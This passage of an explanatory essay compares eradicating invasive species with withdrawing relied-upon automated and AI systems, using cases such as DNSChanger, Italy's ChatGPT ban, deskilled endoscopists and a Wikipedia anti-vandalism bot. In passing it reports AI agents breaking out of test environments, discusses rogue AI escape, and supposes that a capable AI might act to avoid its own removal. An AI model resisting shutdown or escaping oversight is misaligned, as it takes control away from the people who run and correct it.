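The depth of the crash also depended on how easily the animals can find sparse plants. If they find them easily, they keep eating at nearly full speed until almost nothing is left, and the crash is severe. If they don't, they eat much less as the plants become scarce, so the plants start recovering sooner and the crash is milder.

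Managers rarely know all the numbers in such a model. Haller-Bull and Bode therefore trained a computer program on about 2.4 million simulations to predict the size of the crash from five facts: the intensity of control, the growth rate of the plants and three details of how the animals feed. It identified 97 per cent of the worst crashes, in which more than 80 per cent of the animals died, but also put 30 per cent of the mildest cases in that group. Haller-Bull and Bode had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer disasters, so a manager who followed the program would sometimes slow the control work unnecessarily.

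No one has tested the program on a real ecosystem. The model also leaves out seasons, competitors and deaths from old age, and assumes that all three species were in balance when control began. There are possible examples in Australia, where bandicoots in one national park and woylies (small marsupials) in the south-west increased and then crashed while managers were controlling foxes. Ecologists have proposed other causes in both cases.

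The model is more useful for control than for eradication. A manager who only wants fewer foxes can choose to kill them slowly, but an eradication team can't go slowly for long because it has to kill rats faster than they breed. A slower pace is more realistic when the invader breeds slowly and managers can keep it from spreading, as in the gradual schedule for cordgrass in San Francisco Bay.

### The green crabs of Seadrift Lagoon

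Seadrift Lagoon in California shows the risk of removing most of an invasive population without eradicating it. Managers tried to trap every European green crab there. After they had removed about 90 per cent, the population increased 30-fold, according to UC Davis writer Kerlin in *When 'Eradicated' Species Bounce Back with a Vengeance*. A 30-fold increase from the remaining 10 per cent would be about three times the original number.

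The reason was that adult green crabs eat young ones. *Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect, and the failure to eradicate an invasive* (Grosholz et al., 2021) concluded that trapping had removed the adults that used to keep the young scarce, so far more young crabs survived. Tank experiments confirmed that adults eat young crabs and can limit their numbers by doing so. Genetic data showed that the lagoon's crabs were largely cut off from other populations, so newcomers were unlikely to explain the increase. Ecologists call this kind of increase after removal the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew two heads for each one cut off.

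The surge had a different cause from the boom in Haller-Bull and Bode's model, where the native prey multiplies because its predator has gone, and then runs out of food. In the lagoon, the invader itself multiplied, because adult green crabs had been the main predators of young ones. To foresee this, managers would have had to know what adult green crabs eat. Counting the other species in the lagoon would not have revealed the danger.

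The researchers now advise keeping the crabs at a low level that protects native species without setting off another surge. Sustained trapping may achieve this, but it takes a lot of work. In the model from *An integrated integral projection model (IPM2) to disentangle size-structured harvest and natural*, light trapping makes little difference, while 2,800 of the most effective traps, set all year, reduce the crabs to a quarter of their untrapped number. The remaining crabs are all less than 60 mm across. *Trapping Callinectes sapidus (Atlantic Blue Crab) in the Mediterranean*, a 2026 review, found that green crabs often rebound even where trapping is most intense.

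Trying to eradicate invaders can still make sense. Rats also recover quickly if some survive, but managers have cleared them from hundreds of islands because poison can reach every animal. Eradication attempts are riskier where the last few per cent of the population are very hard to catch and the adults suppress their own young.

### What waiting costs

Because an invader goes on killing while managers study it, delay is worthwhile only if:

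years of delay × yearly loss < reduction in the chance of a bad outcome × loss if it happens

Suppose the cats on an island kill 1,000 adult petrels a year and a proper study of the food web would take three years. The cats would kill 3,000 petrels during the study. Suppose also that a rat boom after the cats were removed would kill 10,000 petrels, and that the study would cut the chance of a boom from 30 to 10 per cent. The study would then save 2,000 petrels on average, fewer than the cats would kill in the meantime, so the managers should start removing cats without it. If a rat boom would kill 20,000, the study would save 4,000 on average, and the managers should do it first.

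Botelho's results suggest that a study may help less than managers expect, since even complete counts may not show what a removal will do. Managers may learn more from a few weeks spent on simpler questions than from years of counting. These questions include what the predator eats, whether it is suppressing another pest, and whether a native species has nothing else to live on. On Santa Cruz, the remains in a few nests were enough to show that eagles ate both piglets and foxes.

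If the island has the only population of a species, the risk of losing it permanently can be a reason to delay a removal, because saving petrels wouldn't make up for that loss. But the risk of extinction can also be a reason to act quickly. White-headed petrels on Macquarie were probably close to disappearing before managers removed the cats, and the last cats died more than ten years before anyone could remove the rabbits, rats and mice. If managers had been required to remove every invader at the same time, the cats would have stayed until then.

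Raymond's team recommended joint removal on Macquarie but likewise said that delaying action to collect more data is often impractical or unwise. Joint removal is the safest plan where it is possible, but it may never be possible on Christmas Island.

When an agency can remove only one invader, it can still prepare for the others. Before removing cats, for example, it can count the rats, decide how large an increase would be too large, and set aside the money and poison to control them. This takes much less time than a full study. It would not have been enough on Macquarie, where managers had planned to control the rabbits with a virus that then went out of production. An agency therefore also needs to know that the method it plans to use on the remaining invaders will still be available in five years.

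## What has happened when automated and AI systems were withdrawn

Software is usually easier to restore than an eradicated species, so researchers can often compare the same people with and without a system. Withdrawing a system can do damage because people lose a service they relied on, or because they lost a skill while the system did the work for them. It can also release a harm that the system was suppressing, as when rabbits multiply after cats are removed from an island. Most of the evidence so far concerns lost services, and people have usually found a slower or less convenient way to manage.

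### Malware that computers needed

In 2011 US authorities broke up a criminal network but couldn't safely switch off its servers, because millions of computers needed them to reach the internet. Computers use domain name system (DNS) servers to turn a web address into the numerical address of the machine that holds the page. Malware called DNSChanger switched infected computers to the criminals' DNS servers, which could send users to malicious sites. The computers then depended on those servers, much as a native species can come to depend on an invader.

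The FBI, NASA investigators and Estonian police arrested members of the DNSChanger ring on 8 November 2011. By then the ring had infected as many as 4 million computers, according to Route Fifty's *Judge grants extension on DNSChanger server shutdown* (2012). The authorities had planned to shut down the ring's servers quickly, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will You Lose Your Internet Connection on the 9th of July?* reports that this might have disconnected some four million people. The FBI instead obtained a court order letting the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium run clean servers in their place.

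The order was due to expire on 8 March 2012, and many computers were still infected as the date approached. Over the previous month, the replacement servers had handled an average of 430,000 infected internet addresses, according to The Hacker News' *FBI get 4 more months to fight with DNSChanger* (2012). The number of infected computers may have been much higher, since a whole office can share one address. A security firm also found infections at at least 94 of the Fortune 500 companies and at three major government agencies. One internet provider estimated that about 50,000 of its customers were infected, according to the government's request for more time, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2012). The court moved the deadline to 9 July.

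US-CERT's *DNSChanger Malware* (2012), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, warned that DNSChanger could also stop antivirus software from working properly. The extra time kept owners online but left that weakness in place, and they had little reason to suspect a problem while their web pages still loaded.

Some internet providers began setting up their own replacement servers. Someone involved in the original replacement service objected, in an account for CircleID, that this managed the providers' risk without cleaning the computers, and raised the possibility of deliberately cutting off infected computers in small batches to get their owners to act. A provider could then deal with one batch of customers before starting the next, much as managers in San Francisco Bay can clear invasive cordgrass only as fast as native plants replace it.

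There was little reported disruption when the servers went off on 9 July. The eight months of preparation probably helped, but the service was also easy to replace. Any properly run DNS server returns the same results, so owners who cleaned their computers lost nothing.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded to them. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, measured the ban's effect on programmers. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, ending before the Easter holiday.

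Kreitmeir and Raschky's method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. The team on Ilha do Meio made a similar comparison with a nearby island that still had rats. Suppose that before the ban 20 per cent of programmers in both Italy and the other countries posted some work on a typical day, and that afterwards 21 per cent did in Italy and 19 per cent elsewhere. The estimated effect would be an increase of 2 percentage points, a tenth of the original share. They also adjust for each programmer's usual level of activity and for differences between days.

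Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, although they closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and the quality of their work improved, but the effect then shrank.

Beginners may have done better because they were no longer losing time to wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. The result for beginners is disputed, however. *Beyond Code* (2025), which used the same ban, found that access to ChatGPT made novice developers more productive, and noted that the other study had covered only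 a short period.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, an early version of their paper, that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two business days after the ban and then recovered. That figure was based only on releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish. On an average day only 2.4 per cent of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation made a release, and the ban lowered this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same programmers' output showed no significant change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect on any measure.

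The early version also found a drop in output among programmers with few followers, and suggested that they might be less skilled. The later result is almost the reverse. The 2024 paper explicitly replaces the early version and covers more than four times as many programmers, so the 50 per cent figure is not good evidence of how much anyone depended on ChatGPT.

The ban was also easy to avoid. Italians searched much more for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and used Tor, a network that conceals internet addresses, more than before. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, still worked, as did the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few programmers could have forgotten how to work without it. The ban therefore shows the effect of losing one of several new tools for a few days, and someone who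 has handed over most of a job to an AI system for years might fare very differently.

### People who gave up their assistants

Two 2026 studies went further than the Italian ban by asking people to give up AI assistants altogether. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to stop using assistants for two weeks and the other 319 to stop for one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants.

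People who stopped for two weeks did not spend significantly more or less time working than the others, but they met more people in person and became less lonely by comparison. The difference in loneliness between the groups was small, at 0.10 standard deviations, and was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended.

In 7.7 per cent of written comments, participants said they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks and seldom for company, but asking a colleague for help is also a way of spending time with someone. The assistants had apparently displaced some human contact, which returned once they were gone. This looks more like the usual result of removing an invader, where native species recover, than like the exceptions, where removal causes ecological damage.

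The experiment gives weaker evidence about work. It measured time spent working, and a person might produce much less in the same eight hours. All participants had also agreed in advance to give up AI in return for $40 a week. People whose jobs depended heavily on it had good reason to refuse, so the experiment probably left out the people a withdrawal would hurt most.

The lasting effect on loneliness is less certain too. Only 442 people answered the final survey, including 76 per cent of the two-week group and 66 per cent of the one-day group. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison would be misleading. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI and may have expected to feel better as a result.

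People with older ChatGPT accounts had larger reductions in loneliness, whereas minutes of daily use had no clear influence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more deeply built into people's routines over the years. If so, tests on recent adopters will underestimate the effects of withdrawal, whether good or bad.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at work, but with only ten people. All were frequent users in South Korea, and six were students. The participants gave up large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for four working days and wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model.

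Participants said that tasks took longer than they had expected. One adjusted her schedule or worked overtime, while another put jobs off until the study was over. Some accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. Participants went back to search engines, which they now found tiring to use, and asked other people for help, though several worried about being a burden. But they also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own.

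All ten participants said that relying on language models had impeded their skills. A junior developer said he couldn't even catch a bug. Oh and her co-authors instead interpret the disruption as a sign that people had reorganised their work around instant help, and warn against treating it as a loss of individual skill. Nobody had tested the participants before they began using AI, so the study can't determine which interpretation is right. One participant also said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, so even this small group avoided some of the hardest tasks.

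People can't choose a convenient week for an unplanned outage. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to deliver and protect their pages, disrupted ChatGPT and other services. Oh and colleagues cite news reports of how heavily workers relied on ChatGPT, but such reports don't measure how much work people lost or how quickly they caught up.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

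The US government forced a more sudden withdrawal in June 2026, but it came too soon after launch to reveal much dependence. The AI company Anthropic had just introduced Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a locked-down version of it. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) describes how an export control order led the company to pull both models.

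The 12 June order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes a statement in which Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure describes how many people could use the model, not how many relied on it. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) says the suspension came just days after the launch. Few people could have rebuilt their work around the model by then, and those who had used an older one could go back to it. Nobody seems to have measured what users lost during the 18-day suspension.

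Users may have noticed more of a difference after the model came back. Anthropic had added a program that screens requests and passes blocked ones to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that the program would sometimes block ordinary coding and debugging. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports tests by a group called BridgeMind, in which Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 after it. Nobody has independently verified those scores, but if they are even roughly right, users may not get the same service when a model returns under the same name.

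Anthropic also planned to end access through ordinary subscriptions on 8 July and charge for use instead, but postponed the change to 12 July after complaints. For someone who can't pay the new price, the change has much the same effect as a ban. It also makes researchers' work harder, because the people who stop using a model because of its price are probably those who needed it least.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

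The strongest evidence that people can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the large bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. One measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the doctor had the system's help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

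The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so the true drop could be fairly small or very large. If the estimate is right, doctors working without the system would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before.

But the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more even if they had never used AI. Data from similar centres that never introduced the system would have helped to test this, as data from the other countries did in the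 Italian study.

The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, more than they found unaided at the time but less than the 28.4 per cent they had found before the system was introduced. AI usually raises the detection rate, so either the doctors had lost so much skill that the system only partly made up for it, or the patients or working conditions had also changed. Changes in patients or working conditions seem likely to explain at least some of the fall, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

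The doctors may instead have kept their skill but become less attentive. Someone used to a prompt on the screen might search less carefully without one. The patient is equally badly off either way, but the difference matters to a hospital preparing for an outage. Doctors might recover their attention within days of learning that the system had gone, whereas a lost skill could take months of practice to rebuild. The Polish comparison can't separate these possibilities, because the doctors kept switching between examinations with and without AI.

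### Vandalism on Wikipedia when a bot stopped

The clearest example of a released harm is older and involves ClueBot NG, a program whose one narrow job is to find vandalism in the English-language Wikipedia and reverse it automatically. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, treated these failures as natural experiments and measured how long damaging edits lasted with and without the bot.

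When a Wikipedia bot that reverses damaging edits went down, the time it took to reverse such edits almost doubled. At first, a smaller share of the edits made during these outages was reversed, but other editors eventually dealt with the damaging ones. In a post about a paper on the outages, Geiger (2013) says people took over the bot's work, but far more slowly. Wikipedia already had many volunteers checking edits, some using software, so it did not have to build a replacement from nothing.

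A simple calculation shows what the delay meant for readers:

damaging edits visible at any moment = new damaging edits per hour × average hours before someone reverses them

If vandals made 60 such edits an hour and each lasted 10 minutes on average, readers could come across 10 of them at any moment. If each lasted 20 minutes on average, readers could come across 20, even though the vandals were making edits at the same rate.

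This resembles prey release in that the bot had been limiting damage done by others, and the damage grew when it stopped. The evidence that the bot's absence was responsible is also stronger than the evidence about cats on Macquarie Island. The cats disappeared once, at about the same time as the virus supply failed. The bot stopped four times, and some other change is much less likely to have coincided with all four.

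But vandalism, unlike rabbits, doesn't reproduce. Editors could work through the backlog, and the harm didn't destroy anything that would take decades to grow back. An outage of a few weeks can't show what would happen if the bot never returned. Volunteers might become better organised, or tire of the extra work and leave. Vandals might become more active if they noticed their edits lasting longer.

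The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have allowed a more serious harm. Market Realist reports that Anthropic had formed a coalition with companies including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase to find and patch weaknesses in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. Without the models, some weaknesses might have gone unpatched for longer. There is no published evidence that attackers benefited during the 18-day suspension, and Anthropic said other available models could find the minor weaknesses that had prompted the government's concern. To detect such a harm, researchers would need to compare how quickly the companies patched their software before and during the suspension.

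## Whether the ecological lesson carries over to embedded AI systems

The ecological lesson carries over in part. Like removing an established invader, withdrawing an AI system could release a harm it was suppressing, or leave people without a service they can no longer get elsewhere. But people run these systems and can usually switch them back on. The danger is greatest where the people or software that used to do the work are gone, and where many organisations rely on one supplier.

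This conclusion is mostly inference. Some writers have compared AI with invasive species, and others have warned that societies will come to rely on AI too heavily to control it, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of withdrawing an AI system with eradicating an invader.

### Comparisons with invasive species

Most writers who compare AI to an invasive species worry about its arrival and spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects many AI agents to compete and selection to favour the selfish ones, so he likens dangerous agents to an invasive species. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that makes tools for building AI software, Perrigo (2026) used the comparison in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* to explain the risk of an AI escape.

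The public rarely thinks of AI as a lifeform that can spread by itself. Only 229 of the metaphors for AI collected in *From tools to thieves* (2025), about 2 per cent, described it that way, and some of those were admiring, such as a "tree of knowledge".

Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, come closest to the ecologists' worry about removal. They call a technology feral if it was once tame but has slipped out of control, like the goats that people took to islands, where they destroyed the vegetation. They warn that trying to control a feral system can make it more dangerous, because a hurried fix may push the unwanted behaviour somewhere less visible. They therefore recommend small interventions that people can monitor and reverse.

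But they don't discuss what would happen if someone removed a widely used AI system, and the goats in their example do damage by staying on the island. Their main historical example is the printing press, which helped set off the Reformation before rulers brought it partly under control. In that case a technology became less disruptive without being removed, so it provides little evidence about the effects of removal.

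Other writers object to the biological language. In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen (2025) questions accounts that recast AI as a non-human species under the same evolutionary pressures as living things. In the Aeon essay *Ecology’s war on ‘invasive’ species isn’t science*, a philosopher of science argues that moral attitudes influence how biologists treat "invasive" species. Calling an AI system invasive could likewise suggest, before anyone has assessed what it does, that it should be removed.

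Today's AI systems also don't fully meet the definition of an established invader, because they don't sustain themselves. Sourbut (2026) says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CBS News in *Could AI really take over the internet?* that agents would need human help to get much more computing power. An embedded AI system stops when people stop supplying it, so in this respect it is closer to a crop than to a feral cat. If a system did escape and pay for its own computers, the hard part of removing it would be finding every copy, as it is with the last few rats on an island.

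The comparison with eradication requires only that people, organisations or other software have adjusted to what an AI system does, so the system needn't be alive. The DNSChanger servers were ordinary computers, and the authorities still couldn't safely switch them off.

### The argument that reliance becomes hard to reverse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to educate them. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

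If AI does more of the work, companies and governments will need people less. Each has a reason to hand over more tasks, and any that hold back lose ground to the rest. Trying to fix the problem in one place can move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and his co-authors think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

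"Anticipatory disinvestment" is the part of their argument that matters most for withdrawal. Once people expect AI to take over a task, companies have less reason to train staff for it and students have less reason to learn it. This can begin before any AI system does the task well. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary, which further discourages training.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens if AI stays, and don't examine the withdrawal of a single system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and similar ones for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A ban or a long outage would be such an interruption. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how deep integration of AI could weaken a society until some critical event triggers a catastrophe.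 A sudden withdrawal could be that event, although the paper's scenario is about people who lose their jobs to AI and can't afford basic necessities.

These arguments are about where incentives lead, and none includes a measure of how dependent anyone is on AI now. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. To judge the danger of withdrawal, researchers would also need to know how many people can still do the work without AI, and how long it would take to train more.

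### The argument that institutions will adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it as something like a separate species. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, which would give institutions time to adjust. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does so.

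They also describe engineering methods that would make a withdrawal safer, although they recommend them for controlling AI and preventing accidents. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong, a circuit breaker stops it automatically when it crosses a set limit, and redundancy means having a spare for any critical part. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that institutions will have to respond quickly to effects that nobody can foresee. In his slides for a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes about catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track".

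As evidence that adoption is slow, they cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Those figures are more than two years old. The share of working hours is also a national average, so a hospital could depend entirely on one AI system even if most workers barely use the technology.

Competition is central to both arguments. Kulveit and colleagues think companies that insist on close human oversight will lose out to their rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo has done well and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

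This is fair evidence that companies pay for failures that everyone can see, but weaker evidence that they will keep people who can take over when a system stops. A car crash makes the news, but a company that has stopped training staff has lower costs and looks no worse than its competitors until the system goes down. Researchers could test the two predictions by comparing similar companies with and without a manual backup, both in ordinary years and after an outage. If those with a backup lose most of their customers before an outage, Kulveit and colleagues are right about the competitive pressure.

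### What an AI system could be holding down

An AI system that defends a computer network is the most obvious candidate for release, because attackers could take advantage of its withdrawal. How much protection is lost depends on how the system works. Sourbut says that much of cyber defence consists of finding weaknesses at least as soon as attackers do and patching them. Patches keep working after the system that found the weaknesses is gone, so the danger would grow gradually as new weaknesses appeared. But if a system blocks attacks as they arrive, its protection ends when it stops.

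Some malicious software copies itself, so it can multiply as rabbits do. Suppose each infected computer passes the software on to *R* others before someone cleans it. After *n* rounds of infection:

newly infected computers = computers infected at the start × Rⁿ

If 10 computers are infected and a defensive AI keeps *R* at 0.8, only about one new infection occurs in the tenth round. If withdrawing the AI raises *R* to 1.5, about 577 occur in that round. But if *R* rises only to 0.9, perhaps because antivirus programs and careful staff prevent most infections, the outbreak still dies out. Withdrawal causes a boom only if it moves *R* from below 1 to above it. Ecologists faced a similar question on Macquarie Island about how strongly cats had been suppressing rabbits.

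Unlike rabbits, attackers can learn in advance that a defence will be removed. Publicly announcing that a widely used defence is about to shut down might bring more attacks, so an organisation has a reason to put a replacement in place before the announcement.

An AI system might also limit what other AI systems do. Suppose two companies' agents bid for the same limited supply of computing time. If one company withdraws its agent, the other agent can buy more computing time and do more of its own work. This would resemble mesopredator release, though nobody seems to have documented such a case.

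The most literal example comes from New Zealand, where researchers at Te Pūnaha Matatini (2025) used a mathematical model to study an AI-guided trap for controlling an invasive species. The pest could return once the trap stopped working, but that is true of any control method and has little to do with AI.

Operators could measure how much protection an AI system provides by turning it off in randomly chosen parts of a network, leaving other defences running, and comparing how many planted test attacks get through with and without it. This would be a better test than counting the attacks the system blocks, because something else might have stopped many of them. Data on what cats ate on Macquarie Island had the same limitation, since some of their prey might have died anyway.

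### Whether the old provider still exists

The most useful question about dependence is what met the need before and whether it could do so again. Skuas on Macquarie Island suffered when the rabbits they ate were removed, because cats and rats had already destroyed most of the petrels they could have eaten instead. People who gave up ChatGPT for a few days managed better because they still had search engines and colleagues.

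A skill can disappear without anyone deciding to get rid of it. Suppose an organisation has 20 people who can do a job by hand, stops training new ones when it brings in an AI system, and loses 10 per cent of those who remain each year. It will have about 12 after five years and 7 after ten, and those 7 may be out of practice. If it withdraws the system in the tenth year, training takes two years, and other organisations have also stopped training people, it can't quickly train or hire enough people to get back to 20.

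The supervisors that Narayanan and Kapoor expect might preserve some of this skill, but checking work is different from doing it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that when a person has to approve every decision an AI system makes, they can end up approving decisions without reviewing them properly. A supervisor who has approved schedules for years without changing them may not be able to make one.

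An organisation can also replace one AI system with another, often within hours if the task is common. This keeps the service going, but the organisation still depends on AI, as the rails in San Francisco Bay still depended on the hybrid cordgrass after crews stopped killing it. A second AI system is a good substitute if the problem lies in one product, but it helps little if a law bans all such systems or if both products run on the same failing servers.

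However, an organisation may use a system every day without depending on it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In practice, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to recognise cases that doctors had already found. A hospital that switched off such a tool might lose very little.

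The best evidence would come from practice runs. An organisation could do without the system for a day every few months and record how much work people complete and how many mistakes they make. If the results get worse each year, the organisation is losing its ability to work without the system. A one-day trial would still underestimate the effects of a long withdrawal, because people can postpone difficult work or stay late for one day.

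### Reasons to expect less damage or more

A company that keeps a copy of its model can restart it after a withdrawal. Organisations can record every task an AI system carries out, whereas ecologists have to infer what a cat ate from its stomach contents. Organisations can also build a substitute before withdrawing a system, and can withdraw it from one office while keeping it in another.

Each of these advantages has a limit. Restarting a system brings back the service, but doesn't undo what happened while it was off. Restarting is also least useful when the system was dangerous, because nobody wants to switch it back on. Records show what the system did, but not which attackers it discouraged or which skills people stopped practising because of it. Substitutes cost money, which may look wasted in every year without an outage.

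In other respects, withdrawing AI is riskier than removing an invader. Clearing cats from one island doesn't affect the rabbits on other islands, but a few AI companies supply customers all over the world. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different system, and each system is down on 1 per cent of days. Each hospital loses three or four days a year, and its neighbours can almost always help. If all ten use the same system, each still loses three or four days, but they all lose the same days, so none can take the others' patients.

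In 2024, a security company distributed a faulty software update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. The cause was a faulty product, not a withdrawal, but the incident shows how quickly trouble at one supplier can spread. By contrast, Macquarie's rabbits took about five years to reach their peak after the last cat died, which gave people time to see what was happening.

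Large organisations can also fail at about the same time for separate reasons. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration all had disruptions in November 2026, a US cabinet secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. To find out how many organisations would fail from a shared cause, regulators would need a list of each one's suppliers and of those suppliers' own suppliers.

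Vishal Misra, a computing expert at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet has no central switch and can survive the loss of any part. This decentralisation protects the network, but the services people use over it can still depend on a few companies. *Culture in the Code* (2026) calls the lack of diversity in AI a systemic risk and compares it with German scientific forestry, in which foresters replanted woods without the undergrowth that had sheltered game, birds and insects. The paper is mainly about diversity of knowledge, but an organisation takes a similar risk if it discards old software and paper-based procedures because they look redundant.

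A capable AI system might also act to avoid its own removal.

### A hospital withdraws its agent

Suppose a hospital uses one AI agent to book 400 appointments and sort 2,000 security alerts each day, and about five of those alerts are real attacks. Seven schedulers used to make the bookings, about 60 a day each, but only two still work there. The hospital has two security analysts, who can each check 150 alerts a day. These numbers are invented, and there seems to be no published study of such a case.

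If the hospital switches the agent off overnight, the two schedulers can book 120 appointments a day, and the backlog grows by 280 a day. If five new schedulers start after 20 working days, 5,600 appointments are waiting. The seven schedulers can book 420 a day, only 20 more than the hospital needs, so they would take 280 working days to clear the backlog, and patients could feel the effects of a one-month staff shortage for more than a year. Adding two temporary schedulers could cut the time to 40 working days.

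Meanwhile the analysts can check only 15 per cent of the alerts. If they pick at random, they miss on average more than four of the five real attacks each day. An attack that gets through could disable the booking software as well, so the two losses could make each other worse.

In a staged withdrawal, the hospital gives the schedulers 120 bookings a day at the start and 60 more each time a recruit finishes training. If one recruit is ready every two weeks, the agent stops booking appointments after ten weeks and no backlog develops. Over the same ten weeks, the analysts test a replacement security filter on the same alerts as the agent. Both might miss the same attacks, so the analysts also plant some harmless fake attacks. They switch over only when the replacement catches about as many attacks as the agent.

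Ten weeks is too long if attackers have taken control of the agent or it has begun to act outside its instructions. The hospital could then immediately remove the agent's access to the security system and limit it to suggesting appointments for staff to confirm. Ecologists have no equivalent, because they can't stop a cat from eating petrels while letting it eat rabbits. If even letting the agent suggest appointments is unsafe, the hospital has to shut it down completely, cut off outside connections it can do without, and book urgent patients first so that the appointments it loses are the less urgent ones.

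The hospital can find out in advance how much disruption withdrawing the agent would cause. It could turn off the agent's booking in one clinic for a day and count how many appointments the staff can make, and test the security filter before there is any reason to withdraw the agent. Without such tests, its managers would have to guess at the numbers they need to choose between an overnight and a staged withdrawal.

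### When caution becomes a reason never to act

People who want to keep a harmful system can use the same argument, saying that too many people rely on it and that nobody knows what will happen without it. This will often be partly true, and it tends to become more true over time. Zavaleta's team expected side effects from removal to become more likely late in an invasion, and Kulveit and colleagues expect reliance on AI to lead to more reliance.

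Delay makes sense only if someone uses the time to make withdrawal safer:

cost of waiting = monthly harm × months of delay + cost of withdrawal at the end

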